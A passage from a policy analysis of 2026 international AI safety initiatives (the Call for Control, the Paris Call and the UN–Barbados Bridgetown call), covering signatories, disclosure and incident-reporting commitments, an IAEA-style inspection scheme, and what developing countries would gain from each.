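2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
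3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The second request would help developing governments most, and it is close to what Zambia asked for in Geneva. But the signatories did not say whether "trusted evaluation" means that Kenya would receive the results of tests run in Singapore or get help to run its own.

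The request to companies is less clear about who would learn the results. Evaluators would see the model, but nobody would have to publish what the evaluators found. Testing also becomes mandatory only when a government passes a law, and few signatories govern a market large enough to make a frontier developer comply. The European Commission is the main exception.

Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a testing regime. Even "enable verification" is weaker than it sounds, because an office could satisfy it just by accrediting private auditors.

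Five developing countries signed at the launch: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye, which is close to the World Bank's high-income line. Rwanda and Barbados, whose leaders have made the most specific complaints, were not among them. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, which reports his count, does not name the 12 newcomers.

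The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because nearly all frontier developers are based there, and neither country appears to have joined since.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée's resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is more specific than the Call for Control, and companies signed it too. It opens with a shared interest in advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

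According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, developers of advanced models commit to telling the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to helping qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, building ways to shut the systems down, and strengthening internal oversight. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

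Governments, developers and researchers also promise to build a common evaluation framework that draws on the work of the International Network. They will publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They agree to improve early warnings and notices of serious incidents, and to study whether doing so requires a new international mechanism.

The repository could be very useful to a government with one technology adviser. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* notes that a standard format would let readers compare models, which is hard when each company writes system cards in its own style. But the repository would have to name the models, which the Network's published language tests did not do.

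If the developer decides which results are sensitive, it will probably keep a result close to a biological weapons threshold out of the repository, and readers won't know that the result exists. A rule requiring an entry marked "withheld" for every withheld result would help.

The planned evaluations will focus on hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developing governments need other people's results on these dangers, but a health ministry would still not learn from them whether a model understands a patient speaking Kinyarwanda.

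Within a month of the Paris Call's promise of early warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Their 5 December statement mentioned consulting only the US government. The companies did not clearly break the promise, since it concerns serious incidents and nobody is known to have exploited the weaknesses. But a finance ministry in Accra would care about such a discovery at least as much as about most incidents, so the signatories should decide whether the promise also covers discoveries of this kind.

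### Who signed in Paris

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the launch list that the Canadian prime minister's office released. The six states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri signed for civil society.

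All six states are high-income countries, including Bahrain, a small island state. Sierra Leone's head of state or government took part in the meeting, but the country is not on the launch list. Britain and Japan also took part and are not on the list, although Global News counts Japan among the first endorsers.

More leaders signed over the next two weeks. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers before the Bridgetown summit. At the summit, Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The two counts may cover the same states, because one country can have two signatories, as Finland does on the Call for Control. The reports of these counts did not list names, so Sierra Leone may have signed by now.

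BetaKit reported that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign at launch. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The number of AI leaders rose by only one between 9 and 23 November, so Google and Meta cannot both have joined by then unless another company withdrew. It is unclear whether either joined.

In September, Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, which lets a company keep its auditors' findings private. They may object to publishing results or to an agreement that the US government has not joined, or they may be slower to decide.

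Critics mostly accept the Paris Call's contents but doubt that anyone will enforce it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's statement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement" but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

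Without regulators, outsiders will have to check whether companies comply, as METR did with the Seoul pledge. Once the repository exists, they will be able to see which companies have put results in it, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a company warned the right people in time or whether its shutdown mechanism works.

### Macron's condition for access to markets

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. This could give the call some force, because a developer that refused would risk losing customers.

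If the EU adopted this condition, most developers would probably sign, because they can't easily give up such a large market. Developing governments would benefit without doing anything, since anyone could read what the companies published. Barbados could adopt the same condition, but a developer that disliked it might leave.

The weakness is that a company could sign the principles, keep its access to the market and still publish very little. The condition could also hurt the countries it is meant to protect. Neither Google nor any Chinese developer was among the launch signatories, so a ministry that applied the rule then would have had to give up Google's models as well as the downloadable Chinese models, which nobody abroad can switch off.

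A better condition would be that a company puts specified test results in the public repository, whether or not it has signed anything. Journalists could check whether it had done so, and a company that disliked the Paris Call for political reasons could still comply. An open-weight developer with few staff could start with a short entry.

### The Bridgetown call

The Bridgetown call is the only one of the three texts that a developing country co-authored. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, issued it at the end of their summit on 23 November. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal, not an agreement.

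Guterres asked states to draw up a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it to be "globally inclusive and principles-based" and subject to independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But he told reporters at the close that he was calling on member states to "begin discussions" on a framework. Governments could therefore spend the whole year in discussions and say that they had answered the call.

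If the deadline holds, states have until about November 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to follow up with them. He said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* describes a framework that would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. masquenoticiasblog's *Advierten que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* (2026) adds support to help every country put these measures into practice. Governments would also hear about serious incidents across borders. An organisation in Kenya that a model had broken into would be more likely to be warned under such a rule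 than under any law now in force in California or the EU.

Guterres did not say which facts count as basic transparency, who would carry out the independent evaluations, or how quickly a developer would have to report an incident. He has proposed a fund to help countries build capacity, but it has no announced donors.

The framework would give countries a structure for building their own AI safety systems. Gill says it would not be a treaty or a regulation, so each government would still have to turn the transparency requirements into law or contract terms. Guterres also wants national approaches to differ but remain compatible, with comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM. This flexibility makes it easier for governments to join, but also makes it easier for them to do so without changing anything.

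The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) has already proposed that regulators and the UN's scientific panel develop a common framework for testing frontier models, with "disclosure thresholds" and "baseline transparency requirements". A disclosure threshold would set the point at which a developer must disclose more, such as when its model can break into a well-defended network.

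For developing governments, a good baseline would require developers to:

- list every important safety test as published, withheld or never run;
- give results separately for each language tested;
- give notice before a change to safeguards, except for urgent security fixes;
- tell a country's national response team when a model has entered a system there.

None of these requires a developer to reveal its weights or training methods.

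A UN process would give more countries a say than the Paris meeting did. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI governance before. But an agreement among 160 governments may be weaker than one among six governments and ten companies.

It is unclear who will formally support the Bridgetown call. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, although before the summit Gill expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

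### Inspecting AI the way inspectors check uranium

Anews reports that Støre compared the institution proposed in the Call for Control to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the declaration. If the country can't explain a serious mismatch, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

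An AI inspectorate could work in a similar way. Suppose a developer declares that it has listed every safety test it ran on a model. No buyer can check that today, but inspectors could:

1. The developer files the list with a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.
2. Inspectors draw 60 test runs at random from the logs of the developer's computers.
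3. They check that each run is on the list. If the developer left out 5% of its runs, the chance of catching at least one omission is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.
4. They repeat some of the listed tests on a model with the same fingerprint, and add questions that the developer hasn't seen.
5. They publish whether the declaration held up, and keep the dangerous details confidential.

Inspectors would check an AI developer's computer logs, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh uranium. These checks fail if the developer can edit the logs or run tests on computers that the inspectors don't know about. The IAEA has had the same problem. In 1991, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. Countries then negotiated stronger inspection rights, but each government can still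 decide whether to accept them.

The comparison with nuclear inspections works best for computing power. Inspectors can count the specialised chips that developers use for training, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. The trained model is much harder to control because it is a file that someone can copy. Inspectors can use a seal to check that nobody has removed plutonium from a container, but sealing one copy of a model would not help them track the others.

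Inspectors also lack an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. No such number exists for AI, and Anthropic has said that its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in its models. The institution proposed in the Call for Control would convene states when a model crosses a threshold, so governments would first need a measurement they all trust.

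IAEA inspectors enter a country under an agreement with its government. Kenya's signature on the Call for Control does not give inspectors the right to enter an AI company's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI could invite inspectors in, but the US government can discourage such invitations, as it showed in September when it asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute.

The nuclear rules also treat countries unequally, which would be a serious flaw in rules for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI body that copied this arrangement could inspect a university in Nairobi thoroughly, but could inspect Anthropic only if the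 United States offered it for inspection.

Technical help is the half of the nuclear bargain more worth copying. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA still helps poorer countries use it in medicine and farming. An AI equivalent could offer access to models, computing power and training to governments that accept common safety rules. That would address Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping better than a body that only inspected and restricted.

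To protect its secrets, a government can reject particular IAEA inspectors and cover sensitive equipment during some visits, and the agency keeps most detailed findings confidential. AI inspectors could likewise run their tests inside the developer's building and leave with only the scores. The precautions would have to be stricter than at nuclear sites, because a model's weights fit on a disk that someone could carry out. The United States would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI, and China would presumably refuse to let American inspectors into its own developers.

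Confidentiality would limit what developing governments received. Rwanda, for example, would get a verdict and perhaps a summary, much as most countries do from the IAEA. But the inspectors would answer to many governments. The IAEA's board has 35 members, including developing countries, and a similar board would give Rwanda a chance to help choose what inspectors check.

### American opposition

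President Trump rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly the day after the Call for Control. A serious argument for his position is that an international inspectorate would employ people from rival states, and some of them would learn how to get past the safeguards on models that can break into networks. The US government already tests many of these models itself, so it may see little reason to take that risk for other countries' benefit.

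This is a good argument against letting a large international staff handle models without safeguards, but a poor one against publishing test results for each language or telling a foreign ministry that a model has entered its systems. American companies can agree to both measures without their government, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted broadly similar duties in Paris.

An arrangement without the United States could therefore still produce documents, public repository entries and incident notices, but probably not inspections of unreleased American models. It also could not stop the US government from ordering a company to withhold something, as the export order in June showed.

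Allies may not want a single system either. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Britain wants to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 may be a more promising place to agree on a minimum list of disclosures because it includes the United States, China, Brazil, India and South Africa, although most small countries have no seat there.

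### Years of negotiation

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. According to cash.ch, he expects a worldwide agreement to take years, while companies carry on as before. He says the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He thinks executives would soon behave more responsibly if they faced prison sentences or fines in the billions.

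The history of arms control suggests that international disclosure rules could take many years to develop, while a frontier model is out of date within months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 13 years after the IAEA was founded, and the stronger inspection rules came another 27 years later. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have also moved slowly, and governments recently extended them to 2028.

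He is also right that existing legal powers can achieve a lot, since prosecutors don't need a treaty to investigate a break-in. However, enforcement in Brussels or Washington would not by itself give Lesotho any information, and fear of prison might make a company's staff more careful about what they write down.

Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. Guterres's proposed framework should be quicker to agree on than a treaty because it would not be binding. Spielkamp could fairly reply that companies might ignore it for the same reason. The best test of the discussions is whether they produce something useful in the first year, such as a common form for reporting incidents or a working repository, before anyone settles the design of a new institution.

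### Who would run a new body

A new institution could mainly serve the countries that already have expertise. It would need people who can test frontier models, most of whom work for developers or for institutes in rich countries. Those people would probably write the tests, set the thresholds and read the confidential results, while smaller countries received the summary. Kenya's limited role in the International Network's joint tests is a small example.

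The Paris Call gives some grounds for this worry. When its signatories listed hacking, weapons and loss of control as the priorities for evaluation, they included no low- or middle-income countries. These dangers matter everywhere, but a group that included Rwanda and Bangladesh might have added unsafe medical advice in languages that developers rarely test.

The Call for Control includes a promise that countries in all regions will have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and five developing countries had signed the document by launch day. For that promise to have practical effect, the founders of a new body would have to write it into the body's rules. They could reserve paid posts for testers from developing countries, let those countries lead some of the tests, and send every member the same warning at the same time. They would also need to fund staff in those countries who can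 act on the warning.

Leaving the work to existing institutions would not avoid the problem. The testing agreements between frontier developers and a few governments would continue, and developing governments have no vote in them. Even a new body dominated by experts from rich countries would be an improvement for Zambia if it had to publish its results and answer Zambia's questions.
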